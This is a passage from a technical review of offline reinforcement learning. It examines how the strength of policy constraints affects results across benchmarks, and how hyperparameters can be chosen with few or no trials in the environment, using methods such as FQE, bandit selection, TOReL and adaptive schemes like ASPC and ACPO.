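|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| D4RL hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| D4RL hopper, SARSA | 56 | 61 | 50 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
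| Large ant maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the walker data, changing the value method changed scores in the middle column by 2 points, while changing the extraction method could lower them by more than 90. Direct maximisation matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. The ant maze is the main exception, because the result there depended on the values, and no extraction method scored at all with SARSA's.

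Tuning didn't close the gap between weighted cloning and direct maximisation. On the exploratory walker data, weighted cloning still performed poorly even when its weights strongly favoured the best actions. With such weights, the policy learns mostly from a few records and overfits. Weighted cloning also tends to stay among the recorded actions, while direct maximisation can move a little beyond them.

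For direct maximisation, the strength of the cloning term determined which type of data limited performance. In a maze where the agent must reach a given goal, more policy data helped most when the term was strong, and more value data helped most when it was weak. An intermediate strength improved results at nearly every dataset size and did well even with the smallest dataset.

Park and colleagues chose to study methods that learn the values first and don't change them while training the policy. Their agents therefore could not repeatedly exploit and re-estimate errors, the cycle that caused the collapses in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' iterative runs. This makes their results better evidence of how well a stable method can perform than of what makes a method unstable. KL-Control also has no separate extraction step to improve, since it uses one function, $\Psi$, for both its values and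 its choice of action, and changing $c$ changes both at once.

### Sharp drops with flow policies

Many newer methods replace the usual actor with a flow policy, which turns random noise into an action by moving it along a learned velocity field. Such a policy can imitate data with several separate clusters of actions, where a squared-error penalty would pull the policy toward an action between them. Performance still depends on the strength of the penalty, in some tasks more than it did in the BRAC study.

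Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Flow*, train the velocity field towards

$$(a - x_0) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla V$$

where $x_0$ is the starting noise, $a$ the recorded action, and $\nabla V$ the direction in which a partly formed action gains value fastest. The first term imitates the data, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to it. They chose $\lambda$ for each environment from seven values between 0.2 and 20, then tested the neighbours of the chosen value on four tasks from OGBench, a recent benchmark of robot navigation and manipulation. Scores are out of 100, with $\lambda$ in brackets.

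| Task | Weaker penalty | Chosen | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 98 (0.1) | 95 (0.2) | 93 (0.5) |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 61 (0.5) | 87 (1) | 5 (2) |
| Moving two cubes | 12 (1) | 27 (2) | 28 (5) |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 4 | 6 (10) | 19 (20) | 20 (50) |

In the ant maze, any penalty strength $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 works. For the humanoid, doubling $\lambda$ lowers the score from 87 to 5. The two manipulation tasks fail when the penalty is too weak, but practitioners can't guard against this by choosing a larger $\lambda$ than seems necessary on every task, because too strong a penalty ruins performance on the humanoid.

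The chosen strengths span a factor of 100 across environments. Some of that may come from reward scale, because a puzzle with many buttons can have much larger penalties per step than a maze. Doo and colleagues also tested a version with ten critics and a pessimistic target, in which the policies for manipulation tasks choose five actions at a time. Every chosen $\lambda$ in that version was between 0.2 and 1. This again suggests that the right strength depends on the critic, but several tasks also had different rewards in that version. On one puzzle the method scored 0 throughout, so its chosen $\lambda$ there means little.

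Q-Flow also avoids a source of instability unrelated to the values. An older way to train flow policies sends gradients back through every step of the flow. In a two-dimensional test, those gradients spiked severely as the penalty weakened, while Q-Flow's stayed small at every penalty strength. The way a method trains its policy can therefore create a minimum safe penalty strength, and a different training method can lower it.

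Other flow methods need similarly wide searches. *SAC Flow* (2025) uses penalty weights from 100 to 10,000 on different manipulation tasks and notes that the weight strongly affects training. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets separate weights for the critic and the actor. Across its tasks, the critic's weight varies by a factor of 200 and the actor's by a factor of more than 30,000.

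With ranges this wide, researchers tend to space their candidate values far apart, as in ReBRAC's grid, where 0.001 is followed by 0.01. On the humanoid maze, a search over only 0.2, 2 and 20 would have missed the best setting, and the score of 5 at $\lambda = 2$ would have looked like a failure of the method.

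## Choosing settings without free access to the environment

The sweeps in the previous section found good settings by running policies in a simulator. In the BRAC study, Wu and colleagues evaluated each training run ten times, using 20 episodes each time. With 30 settings and five seeds, tuning one method on one dataset took 30,000 episodes, or up to 30 million steps, compared with one million steps in the dataset. Anyone who could run that many trials in a hospital or a factory would have little reason to learn offline.

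A good setting is therefore useful only if it can be found with less testing in the environment. Stopping a run before it collapses raises the same problem. KL-Control often played well early in its Atari runs, but Fujimoto and colleagues could see this only because they kept testing it in the real games.

### Learned values as a guide

The method that needs the least computation is to choose the setting with the highest value estimates from the agent itself. Wu and colleagues tested this by plotting the average Q-value over the last 500 training batches against the true score, with one point for each setting and seed. The Q-values predicted performance poorly even when they stayed within a reasonable range, so discarding the runs that diverged would not have made the method reliable.

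In the three-action state from earlier, choosing the KL penalty strength with the highest soft value picks the worst policy. At strengths of 1, 2 and 5, the soft values were 3.49, 1.64 and 1.25, but the policies earned 0.11, 0.87 and 1.07. A stronger penalty can only lower the best penalised value, so for given Q-values this rule always favours the weakest penalty. Comparing estimated returns without the penalty picks the same policy here, because those returns are 7.4, 2.8 and 1.4.

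Still, choosing a policy is easier than estimating its return, because only the order of the candidates matters. An error that raises every candidate's estimate by the same amount doesn't change that order. Wu and colleagues hoped that this easier problem would allow new solutions.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that the average value the agent's own critic gave at the end of training clearly separated good policies from bad ones, even though the critic was too pessimistic. The policies decide how long to hold buses at stops and were trained on records of buses running without such control. However, they fell into two distinct groups, which are easier to tell apart than a series of similar candidates.

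### Fitted Q evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy produced. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple form of it called fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains a new critic for each candidate policy:

1. Freeze the policy and start a critic with new weights.
2. Draw a batch of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset and compute the policy's action $\pi(s')$ in each next state.
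3. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{target}}(s',\pi(s'))$, or towards $r$ alone if the episode ends.
4. Repeat, copying the critic's weights to the target network at regular intervals.
5. Average $Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the initial states $s_0$ in the dataset, and rank the policies by this number.

Because the policy is frozen, it can't move towards the new critic's errors. In the earlier two-state example, the policy chose *right* because the first network happened to value that action at 5. A new network might value it at 0.2 or −1. FQE can thus remove the advantage of a chance overestimate, but the new value is still a guess because the dataset contains no examples of *right*.

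Paine and colleagues tested FQE on ten simulated tasks. Four were standard control problems, four required a robot arm to handle objects seen through cameras, and two required a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom to run through a course using its own camera. They trained 256 policies per task with three methods: behaviour cloning, critic-regularised regression (CRR), which gives more weight to recorded actions with high estimated values, and D4PG, an actor-critic method with no policy constraint. The policies differed in network size, learning rate and training length, and CRR also had two settings of its loss coefficient. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to check the rankings.

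The critics from training overestimated returns on every task, most for D4PG and least for cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated returns but the lowest actual returns. FQE reduced the overestimation substantially, but it still greatly overestimated the returns of D4PG's humanoid policies.

For cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the true returns (1 means identical order) was above 0.9 on most tasks. Paine and colleagues also measured "regret at 5", the gap between the best candidate overall and the best of the five that FQE ranked highest, which was often close to zero for these two methods. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the rank correlation was low, and this also worsened the ranking across all three methods.

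"Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning" concludes that offline methods are not robust to their hyperparameters, but that selecting hyperparameters from data alone can work. It recommends training with a method that stays close to the behaviour policy, then ranking the trained policies by their estimated value at the initial states, using fitted Q evaluation (FQE) instead of the critic from training. Ranking by how well the critic fits its own targets did poorly, probably because this measures the quality of the critic more than that of the policy.

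The first condition is a problem for anyone tuning a penalty, because a method with a weak penalty behaves much like D4PG, and a single badly overestimated candidate can be selected over better ones. The datasets also came from whole training runs and included both good and bad play, so they covered more actions than data from a single fixed policy would. Regret at 5 is relevant only if someone can test the five selected policies in the real environment.

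FQE has its own hyperparameters, and Paine and colleagues left tuning them as an open problem. They used one set of defaults throughout and tested only the effect of the number of updates, on the four control tasks. The rankings were fairly stable, though D4PG's eventually broke down on one task.

FQE did much worse in a later test. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 16 candidates on each of 16 locomotion datasets, using four methods, two learning rates and two batch sizes. The policies that FQE ranked first averaged 31.0 on the study's scale, while the best candidates averaged 79.0. Paine and colleagues had also found it harder to rank policies from different methods together. But all four methods in this test constrain the policy or its values in some way, so staying close to the data doesn't guarantee a reliable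 ranking.

### Counting the policies tested

Many applications allow a few trials, and what matters then is how good a policy someone can expect to find with them. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, defined the online evaluation budget $B$ as the number of trained policies that a practitioner may test. If a sweep produced $N$ policies with true scores $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$, the expected best score among $B$ random picks is

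$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^B - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^B\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that policy $i$ is the best of those picked. The formula uses only the scores from a single sweep, so researchers can report results for every budget without further training.

Suppose that one method scores 60 at every setting, while another scores 100 at half its settings and 0 at the rest. If we test one randomly chosen setting of each, the first method does better on average, by 60 to 50. If we test two and keep the best, the second method does better, by 75 to 60, and with three tests its average rises to 87.5. A table of best scores would list 100 and 60, without showing that the second method fails at half its settings.

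Real results show the same kind of reversal. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the formula to published scores on the hopper robot:

| Method | 1 policy tested | 3 policies | 8 policies | 30 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | not available | not available |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | not available |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | not available |

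Cloning had only three candidate settings, and CQL needed more than four tests to overtake it. Cloning was also often the better choice when few tests were allowed in experiments on energy management, stock trading and an industrial control problem. The table also shows how unequal tuning can distort a comparison, since CQL had 30 candidate settings and BCQ had 12.

Even equal tuning favours the method whose results vary more across settings, as long as some of those results are very good. This could help explain why KL penalties lost to BCQ on Atari at one setting but won on the robots after 30 attempts each. But nobody has measured how KL-Control's Atari scores vary across settings.

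Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared methods for choosing which policies to test. No method was best everywhere, and random selection could compete with FQE, especially when the budget was small. Choosing the policies whose actions were closest to the recorded ones often worked reasonably well. This amounts to applying a policy constraint after training, and it shares the drawback of favouring policies that improve little on the data.

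At the other extreme, Omi and colleagues trained about 200 policies for most pairs of method and dataset. They argue that testing no longer always takes the most resources, because a model with billions of parameters can take more to train than to test. That may be true of a robot arm in a laboratory, but in a hospital a bad policy can do harm during the test. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure, which counts only the best policy found, is a poor fit for such cases.

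### Counting single episodes

In their own experiments, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged each policy's score over 100 episodes, so testing one policy gave an accurate score but took many trials. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count episodes rather than policies. They point out that many papers describe their methods as offline but report scores after an unstated amount of tuning in the environment. Some papers also use a different range of settings for each task, which in effect makes each task's version a different method. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm plus one fixed range for each hyperparameter.

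Jackson and colleagues' protocol has two stages. First, they draw 20 random settings from a method's range, train a policy with each, and record the returns of many episodes per policy. They then simulate a practitioner who has eight of these policies, drawn at random, and does not know how good they are. A bandit algorithm tries each policy once, then favours those with a high average return so far or with few trials. Each trial reveals the return of a single episode. After every trial, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeated this simulation 500 times for each of ten methods on nine D4RL datasets, covering locomotion, hand manipulation, kitchen tasks and mazes.

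No method did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, the retuned descendant of TD3+BC, was the best method for at least one budget on five datasets, and IQL was the best on four. Outside the locomotion datasets, three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth or above behaviour cloning.

The fixed range may have put ReBRAC at a disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for it, although it had done much worse at 0.99 than at 0.999 in Tarasov and colleagues' AntMaze tests. Whether this is unfair depends on how the higher value would be chosen. Someone who knows that rewards are rare and distant can raise the discount factor without any trials, but if researchers found the adjustment by testing on the same mazes, those tests count as tuning.

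Jackson and colleagues also used the protocol to test a new method, TD3-AWR, which replaces ReBRAC's plain cloning term with IQL's weighted cloning. It beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and lost to it at every budget on one. It beat IQL at every budget on seven. TD3-AWR has more settings to search than ReBRAC, yet on some datasets it did better even with few trials, so extra hyperparameters don't always make a method harder to tune.

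### Distractor policies

On some datasets, the chosen policy got worse for a while as trials accumulated, even though more trials should lead to a better choice. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call distractor policies. Among the ReBRAC policies trained on hopper-medium, one group had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum return. When one of their occasional excellent episodes came in the first trial, these policies looked better than reliably good ones.

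Suppose that four of the eight candidates always score 100. The other four score 110 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 61. If each policy gets the same number of episodes, the results are:

| Episodes so far | Chance of choosing an erratic policy | True average score of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one policy tried) | 50% | 80.5 |
| 8 (one each) | 76% | 70.4 |
| 16 (two each) | 31% | 87.7 |
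| 24 (three each) | 10% | 96.0 |

After eight episodes, the practitioner is worse off than after one. A single lucky episode from any of the four erratic policies is enough to mislead, and trying more policies makes such an episode more likely. In Jackson and colleagues' experiments, the dip also grew deeper as they increased the number of candidates. They advise limiting the number of policies to suit the number of trials available. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when choosing which policies to train further on a fixed budget, the expected shortfall from the best possible choice also grows with the number of candidates.

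A wide sweep can therefore lead to a worse choice when there are few trials. It is more likely to include a good setting, but also a bad one that looks good in one episode. Testing fewer candidates several times each would be safer, if the range is narrow enough that most are decent.

### Using trials for further training

A practitioner who may run trials can also train on the data from them. This is no longer purely offline learning, but it is another way to use the same budget. Bozkurt and colleagues compared several ways of spending 160,000 or 320,000 steps in the simulator. With 16 candidates, the smaller budget allows ten full-length episodes for each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy reachable by further training within the budget, so the two columns are on different scales.

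| How the policy is chosen | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest FQE estimate, no trials | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| FQE's choice, then further training | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Equal testing of all 16 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Adaptive testing and training | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Best of the 16 in hindsight | 79.0 | 75.3 |

Testing each candidate for ten episodes was enough here to find one that was almost the best. Further training of a poorly chosen policy helped much less and sometimes made it worse. On walker2d's medium-expert data, further training lowered the average score from 22.7 to 6.1 at the smaller budget.

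The adaptive method alternates between training a policy for 10,000 steps and testing it for another 10,000. It predicts how good each policy could become and switches when another looks more promising. The smaller budget allows only eight rounds, so at least half the candidates are never tried. FQE's ranking determines which untried policy comes next, and the trial results then correct errors in that ranking. A rough ranking can be useful for this, even though FQE's top choice alone was poor.

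### Tuning with no trials at all

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that users cannot tell from FQE when its estimates are unreliable, and that its own settings usually need calibration in the real environment. Their alternative, TOReL, uses the dataset to learn several models that each predict the next state and reward. It tunes these models with an estimate, made from the dataset alone, of the KL divergence between their predictions and the true environment. This divergence measures the models' errors, not the policy's distance from the data. Fellows and colleagues prove that it limits how far a policy planned with the models can fall short of the best one. TOReL then uses the models' predictions to choose the settings of another offline method, such as IQL or ReBRAC.

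In the TOReL paper's experiments, the method matched or beat selection by off-policy evaluation. It also did about as well as Jackson and colleagues' bandit, or better, without any trials in the environment. If this holds more widely, it would remove much of the burden of tuning a policy constraint. But the models must predict the results of actions that the dataset may not contain, and this same lack of data causes extrapolation error. Differences between the models' predictions can signal the problem, but the predictions can also be similar and wrong.

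### When to stop training

The number of updates is also a hyperparameter, and it may be the most important one for a method that improves and then collapses. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* that offline methods rarely check when to stop. These methods usually run for a fixed number of updates and return the last policy. This avoids choosing a checkpoint by testing policies in the environment, but only if the number of updates wasn't chosen that way.

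Su and colleagues study agents that are allowed to act in the environment, so they pause offline training at intervals, test the policy, and keep the best one. They count these tests against the agent's total budget. In one version, the tests use 50,000 of the 1.5 million steps.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score also overstates its performance. If all 200 checkpoints tested in one of the 2019 Atari runs were equally good and the test errors were independent and normally distributed, the best score would be about 2.7 standard errors above the true average.

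Deciding when to stop training without trials is harder. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, found that learning from recorded data worked well when the data were good enough, but that it was difficult to tell without testing which policy was best and when to stop. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes measures that a practitioner can track to detect overfitting and underfitting, much as one compares training and validation errors in supervised learning. These measures then guide the choice of checkpoint, regularisation and network design. Paine and colleagues included eight training lengths among their candidates, so FQE's good rankings for cloning and CRR also covered the choice of when to stop, although neither method is known for the sudden collapses seen with KL-Control.

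A simple check for KL-Control follows from its formula and needs no trials. If a game has no negative rewards, copying the prior earns at least zero and incurs no penalty, so the correct soft value of a state can't be below zero. A small dip below zero could come from the deliberately pessimistic target, but a large and growing one means the estimates are wrong. A practitioner could then stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. Guo and colleagues' continuation method already uses a similar stopping rule, based on disagreement between critics, but Fujimoto and colleagues did not try one with KL-Control. The check would help only if the values start to fall before the agent's play gets worse, but the 2019 curves show the two falling together.

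## Whether one setting carries over to other games and datasets

Someone who can't run any trials may borrow a setting that worked elsewhere. KL-Control's Atari test reused the settings from the dialogue study and failed in seven of nine games, although it wasn't designed to test whether settings transfer. A proper test involves choosing a setting on some tasks and evaluating it unchanged on others.

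*RL Unplugged* set such a protocol for Atari in 2020. Researchers may tune their settings on nine games by playing them, but must choose settings for the remaining games without playing them. Nobody has published results for a KL penalty strength chosen this way. The most detailed results are for a different kind of regulariser, but they show how well a coefficient can carry over between games.

### Five games for tuning, seventeen for the score

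Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, studied the features of a Q-network, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The network computes each value as a weighted sum of these features. If the features of one state and action closely resemble those of the next, raising the first value also raises the second, which is the spillover described earlier. Kumar and colleagues found that this similarity keeps growing in offline training, even while the average value stays steady. Their regulariser, DR3, penalises it by adding to the training loss

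$$c_0 \sum \phi(s,a)\cdot\phi(s',a')$$

where $\phi$ is the vector of features and $c_0$ the coefficient. They tried four values of $c_0$ on five games, using a random 5% of the DQN replay data, and kept the best value for all 17 games. They also used it on two other datasets, a random 1% of the replay data and the first 10% that the online agent recorded.

The chosen coefficient for the same regulariser was 0.001 when the base method was REM and 0.03, thirty times larger, when it was CQL. One possible reason is a difference in feature size. Doubling every feature quadruples the dot product, so a coefficient that suits one network can be far too strong for another.

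The reported averages cover 17 games, including the five used for tuning. The next table separates those five from the other 12 and shows the number of games in which DR3 raised the score at the end of training.

| Data | CQL, tuning games | CQL, other games | REM, tuning games | REM, other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 2 of 5 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Random 5% (used for tuning) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 12 |
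| First 10% | 5 of 5 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 12 |

Altogether DR3 helped in 23 of 30 cases on the tuning games and 49 of 72 on the others, so the coefficient carried over fairly well. The weakest result is for CQL on the 5% data, where all five tuning games improved but seven of the other twelve got worse. When scores are averaged over the whole of training, nine of those twelve improved. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between the five seeds. The paper also gives two lists of the tuning games, one with Space Invaders and the other with Q\*bert in its place. The table uses the list with Space Invaders.

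Adding DR3 to CQL lowered the final score on all three datasets in some games, including Beam Rider, where it fell from 1,898 to 786 on the 5% data. In Demon Attack, DR3 with the same $c_0$ lowered the final score from 1,970 to 386 on the 1% data but raised it from 4,056 to 8,517 on the 5% data. However, the text gives a CQL penalty of 0.1 for all Atari experiments, while the captions to the results give 1.0 for the smallest dataset and 0.1 for the other two. If the captions are right, CQL itself did not use the same setting on every dataset.

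The headline figures don't show these losses because Kumar and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose eight games score 40, 40, 60, 60, 60, 60, 90 and 90, and a new coefficient changes this to 0, 0, 70, 70, 70, 70, 90 and 90. The interquartile mean rises from 60 to 70 although two games have failed completely, while the ordinary mean falls from 62.5 to 57.5. The interquartile mean stops one or two games with huge scores from deciding a comparison, but it can also leave out failures in a minority of games, which a test of robustness should find.

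For REM, the summary score is also hard to reconcile with the results on individual games. On the first 10% of the data, adding DR3 nearly triples the interquartile mean of the final scores, from 24.9 to 72.4, but only nine of the 17 games improve. In the same tables, plain REM beats plain CQL in 11 games, but its interquartile mean is less than half of CQL's 57.4. The game-by-game counts seem more reliable.

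### The same regulariser on robots

Kumar and colleagues also added DR3 to BRAC, which does have a policy constraint, and trained for two million steps on 15 D4RL datasets. DR3 raised the average final score from 29.5 to 37.3. More than half of that gain came from the half-cheetah expert dataset, where the score rose from 2.1 to 71.5. Scores fell on seven of the 15 datasets, including half-cheetah medium-expert, which dropped from 24.8 to 6.7.

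For CQL on D4RL, Kumar and colleagues chose the DR3 coefficient $c_0$ without looking at scores, taking the smallest of six values at which the average Q-value did not eventually diverge, either up or down. This gave 0.001 for the ant mazes and 1.0 for a set of kitchen tasks. With DR3, the score in one medium maze after two million steps was 73, against 24 for plain CQL. The rule for choosing the coefficient therefore carried over between domains where no single coefficient would have. It is attractive for KL-Control because it would detect Q-values that diverge downward as well as upward. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even with DR3, the Atari scores decline from their peak.

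### One shared strength on the robots

The best settings found for ReBRAC on each dataset suggest that sharing one setting across datasets could hurt performance. On hopper alone, the best actor penalty was 0.001 for random data, 0.01 for medium data and 0.1 for expert data. The expert setting is therefore a hundred times the best value found for random data.

Tan and colleagues ran ReBRAC with the same configuration on all datasets and report that its performance collapsed. They found the same for A2PR, a descendant of TD3+BC that uses extra networks to pick better actions to imitate. They don't explain how they chose the shared setting for ReBRAC, which matters because a setting from the middle of the range would presumably reduce performance less than one from either end.

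With a single setting, A2PR averaged 74.2 on locomotion, 38.8 on the ant mazes and about 5 on twelve hand-manipulation datasets. TD3+BC, with its usual $\alpha$ of 2.5 and a layer-normalised critic, averaged about 46 on those hand datasets. An average over locomotion alone would have made A2PR look like the more robust method. Tan and colleagues ran A2PR themselves as a rival to their own method, so part of its failure may be due to their implementation.

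### Why the right strength moves

How useful imitation is depends on the quality of the data. With expert data, a clone is already close to the best possible policy, so a policy that departs from the data can gain little and may do much worse. With random data, a clone is nearly useless. But quality can't be the only factor, because ReBRAC's best actor penalty does not always rise with it. On the pen-turning task, the best penalty was 0.1 for a small set of human recordings and 0.01 for expert data.

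Coverage and the amount of data explain some of these exceptions. A few human recordings leave most actions untested, so value estimates learned from them are poor even if the people played well. In the theory for single decisions, Huang and colleagues' default strength is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a dataset 100 times larger needs a tenth of the strength. By that rule, a setting tuned on all of the Atari replay data would be too weak for 1% of it.

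The number of action dimensions matters because most distances add up over them. If a policy's mean moves by one standard deviation in every dimension and its spread stays the same, the KL divergence is 0.5 per dimension. The total is 1.5 for hopper, which has three controlled joints, and 12 for the simulated hand in the pen task, which has 24. At the same strength, the penalty for the same relative change in each joint is therefore eight times as large for the hand. A program that averages squared errors over dimensions instead of adding them avoids this, so a strength copied from one code base to another can have a different effect.

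Reward scale also matters for a KL penalty, though not for TD3+BC, as shown earlier.

A practitioner knows the action dimension before training and can allow for it when setting the constraint strength. The dataset's quality and coverage are harder to measure, since it may cover some states well and others badly. This is the main argument for letting the algorithm adjust the constraint strength as it learns.

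### ASPC: two nested updates

Tan and colleagues' method, ASPC (adaptive scaling of policy constraints), makes TD3+BC's $\alpha$ a learned parameter. A larger $\alpha$ means less imitation. The value of $\alpha$ starts at 2.5, and training alternates between two updates.

1. The inner update takes one ordinary TD3+BC step on the actor, using the current $\alpha$.
2. The outer update works out how a slightly different $\alpha$ would have changed that step, then moves $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers a second loss. This happens once every ten actor updates.

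The outer loss has three terms. The first is TD3+BC's own objective, measured after the actor's step. The second is the square of the change the step caused in the average value estimate. The third is that squared change multiplied by the largest squared distance between the policy's action and a recorded one, and by the largest change in that distance.

A simplified calculation shows what the first term does. Let $q$ be the normalised value and $b$ the cloning error. The inner update moves the actor along $\alpha\nabla q - \nabla b$, and a slightly larger $\alpha$ would have moved it slightly further along $\nabla q$. If the gradients hardly change within one step, the first term pushes $\alpha$ up in proportion to

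$$\nabla q \cdot (\alpha\nabla q - \nabla b)$$

This is positive when the actor's current step raises the estimated value, and negative when cloning dominates and the step lowers it. That fits the training curves, where $\alpha$ usually falls or rises only slightly at first, then climbs as the actor shifts from imitation to improvement.

The critic may overestimate the value of an unrecorded action. Moving towards that action then raises the estimated value, so the first term loosens the constraint when it should tighten it. The other two terms are meant to slow this down, and the method did worst in tests with both removed. The second term alone was enough for locomotion and the hand tasks, the third alone helped most in the ant mazes, and a set of simpler mazes called Maze2d needed both.

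The critic must also be stable before $\alpha$ is adjusted. With TD3+BC's original critic, value estimates often diverged while $\alpha$ was changing, and training failed catastrophically. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the critic a third hidden layer and layer normalisation, the same changes that helped ReBRAC.

An idealised version of the update provably never makes the policy worse, provided each step's gain in value exceeds a bound that depends on the policy's distance from the data. The proof uses the policy's true values, but the actual algorithm has only estimates. The algorithm also replaces the bound with a penalty whose unknown constant is set to 1. The result therefore motivates the third term but does not guarantee that the actual algorithm never makes the policy worse.

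### What the ASPC averages contain

Tan and colleagues tested ASPC with one configuration on 39 D4RL datasets, with four seeds each.

| Method | Settings | Locomotion | Maze2d | AntMaze | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPC | one for all | 82.1 | 147.2 | 74.5 | 55.7 |
| wPC | one for all | 77.8 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 27.7 |
| ReBRAC | tuned per dataset | 81.2 | 96.7 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

wPC is another relative of TD3+BC, which gives more weight to imitating better actions.

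The full table of results contains a copying error. TD3+BC's scores for walker2d's medium, expert and medium-expert data are identical to its hopper scores, including the standard deviations. The printed locomotion average for TD3+BC is 70.7, but the printed entries average 69.05. If 70.7 was calculated from the correct entries, the three missing scores add up to about 303. That is plausible, since Han and colleagues list 83.7 and 110.1 for two of them, which would leave about 109 for the expert data. The error therefore probably affects only the three entries and not the average, and it doesn't affect ASPC's or ReBRAC's scores.

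ASPC's 0.9-point lead over ReBRAC on locomotion depends on one dataset, walker2d's medium-replay data, where ASPC scored 97.6 and ReBRAC 77.3. Without that dataset, ReBRAC would have the higher average. ReBRAC scored higher on 11 of the 18 datasets, including all six for half-cheetah. The order on AntMaze is also uncertain. ASPC's scores there are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 test episodes per maze. With so few episodes, chance alone would give the average a standard error of about 2.6 points, and ASPC trails ReBRAC by only 2.3.

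ASPC has a higher average score than ReBRAC across all 39 datasets only because of the three Maze2d tasks. On the other 36, ASPC averages about 72 and ReBRAC about 73. ReBRAC's listed settings are identical for all three Maze2d tasks, so its hyperparameter search may have been less thorough there.

Still, getting within a point of a method tuned separately on every dataset is a strong result for a single configuration. ASPC's $\alpha$ also confirms how much the right constraint strength varies. It settled near 0.1 on the hand tasks with narrow expert data and rose above 10 in the mazes. ReBRAC's hand-picked penalties vary in the same direction, with the weakest in the mazes.

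### Is the adjustment itself what helps?

A method that adapts the strength of its constraint could do well only because it finds a better constant. To test this, Tan and colleagues retrained TD3+BC on each dataset with $\alpha$ fixed at ASPC's final value for that dataset, and again with $\alpha$ changing linearly from 2.5 to that value.

| $\alpha$ | Locomotion | Maze2d | AntMaze | Hand manipulation |
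|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | 70.3 | 61.9 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| Fixed at ASPC's final value | 79.3 | 133.2 | 64.1 | 49.1 |
| Straight line to that value | 77.0 | 103.3 | 56.3 | 47.6 |
| ASPC | 82.1 | 147.2 | 74.5 | 55.7 |

Tan and colleagues describe the first row as TD3+BC with the improved critic, but this may be wrong, because three of its averages (70.3, 28.7 and 49.9) match those Tarasov and colleagues reported for tuned TD3+BC with the original critic. In the main results, the improved critic at 2.5 scores 35.4 on AntMaze.

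The better constant accounts for most of the gain outside the hand tasks. Tan and colleagues conclude from the remaining gain that adapting throughout training is essential. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the value ASPC ends with may not be the best constant. They didn't run the fair comparison, which is a sweep of constants with the same critic.

In BRAC's 2019 sweep, by contrast, fixed weights did modestly but consistently better than BEAR's adaptive weight. The two findings are compatible, because BEAR's weight kept rising to enforce a limit that the policy almost never satisfied, while ASPC has no such limit. The fixed weights in 2019 also only had to work on data from one partly trained policy per robot, which is an easy case for a single value.

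### ACPO: holding a limit

ACPO (automatic constraint policy optimisation), the algorithm in Han and colleagues' paper, does set a limit. It requires the policy's actions to have an average log-probability of at least $\varepsilon$ under a model of the behaviour policy. The strength $\lambda$ then follows a dual update, which tightens the constraint when the policy breaks the limit and loosens it otherwise:

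$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda - \eta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln \pi_b(a|s)] - \varepsilon\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate. The ratio of $\lambda$ to the temperature $c$ is the parameter $k$ from earlier (0 for a support constraint, 1 for a KL penalty, large for imitation). Han and colleagues prove that for fixed values a larger $\lambda$ never lowers the average log-probability, so the update is always in the right direction.

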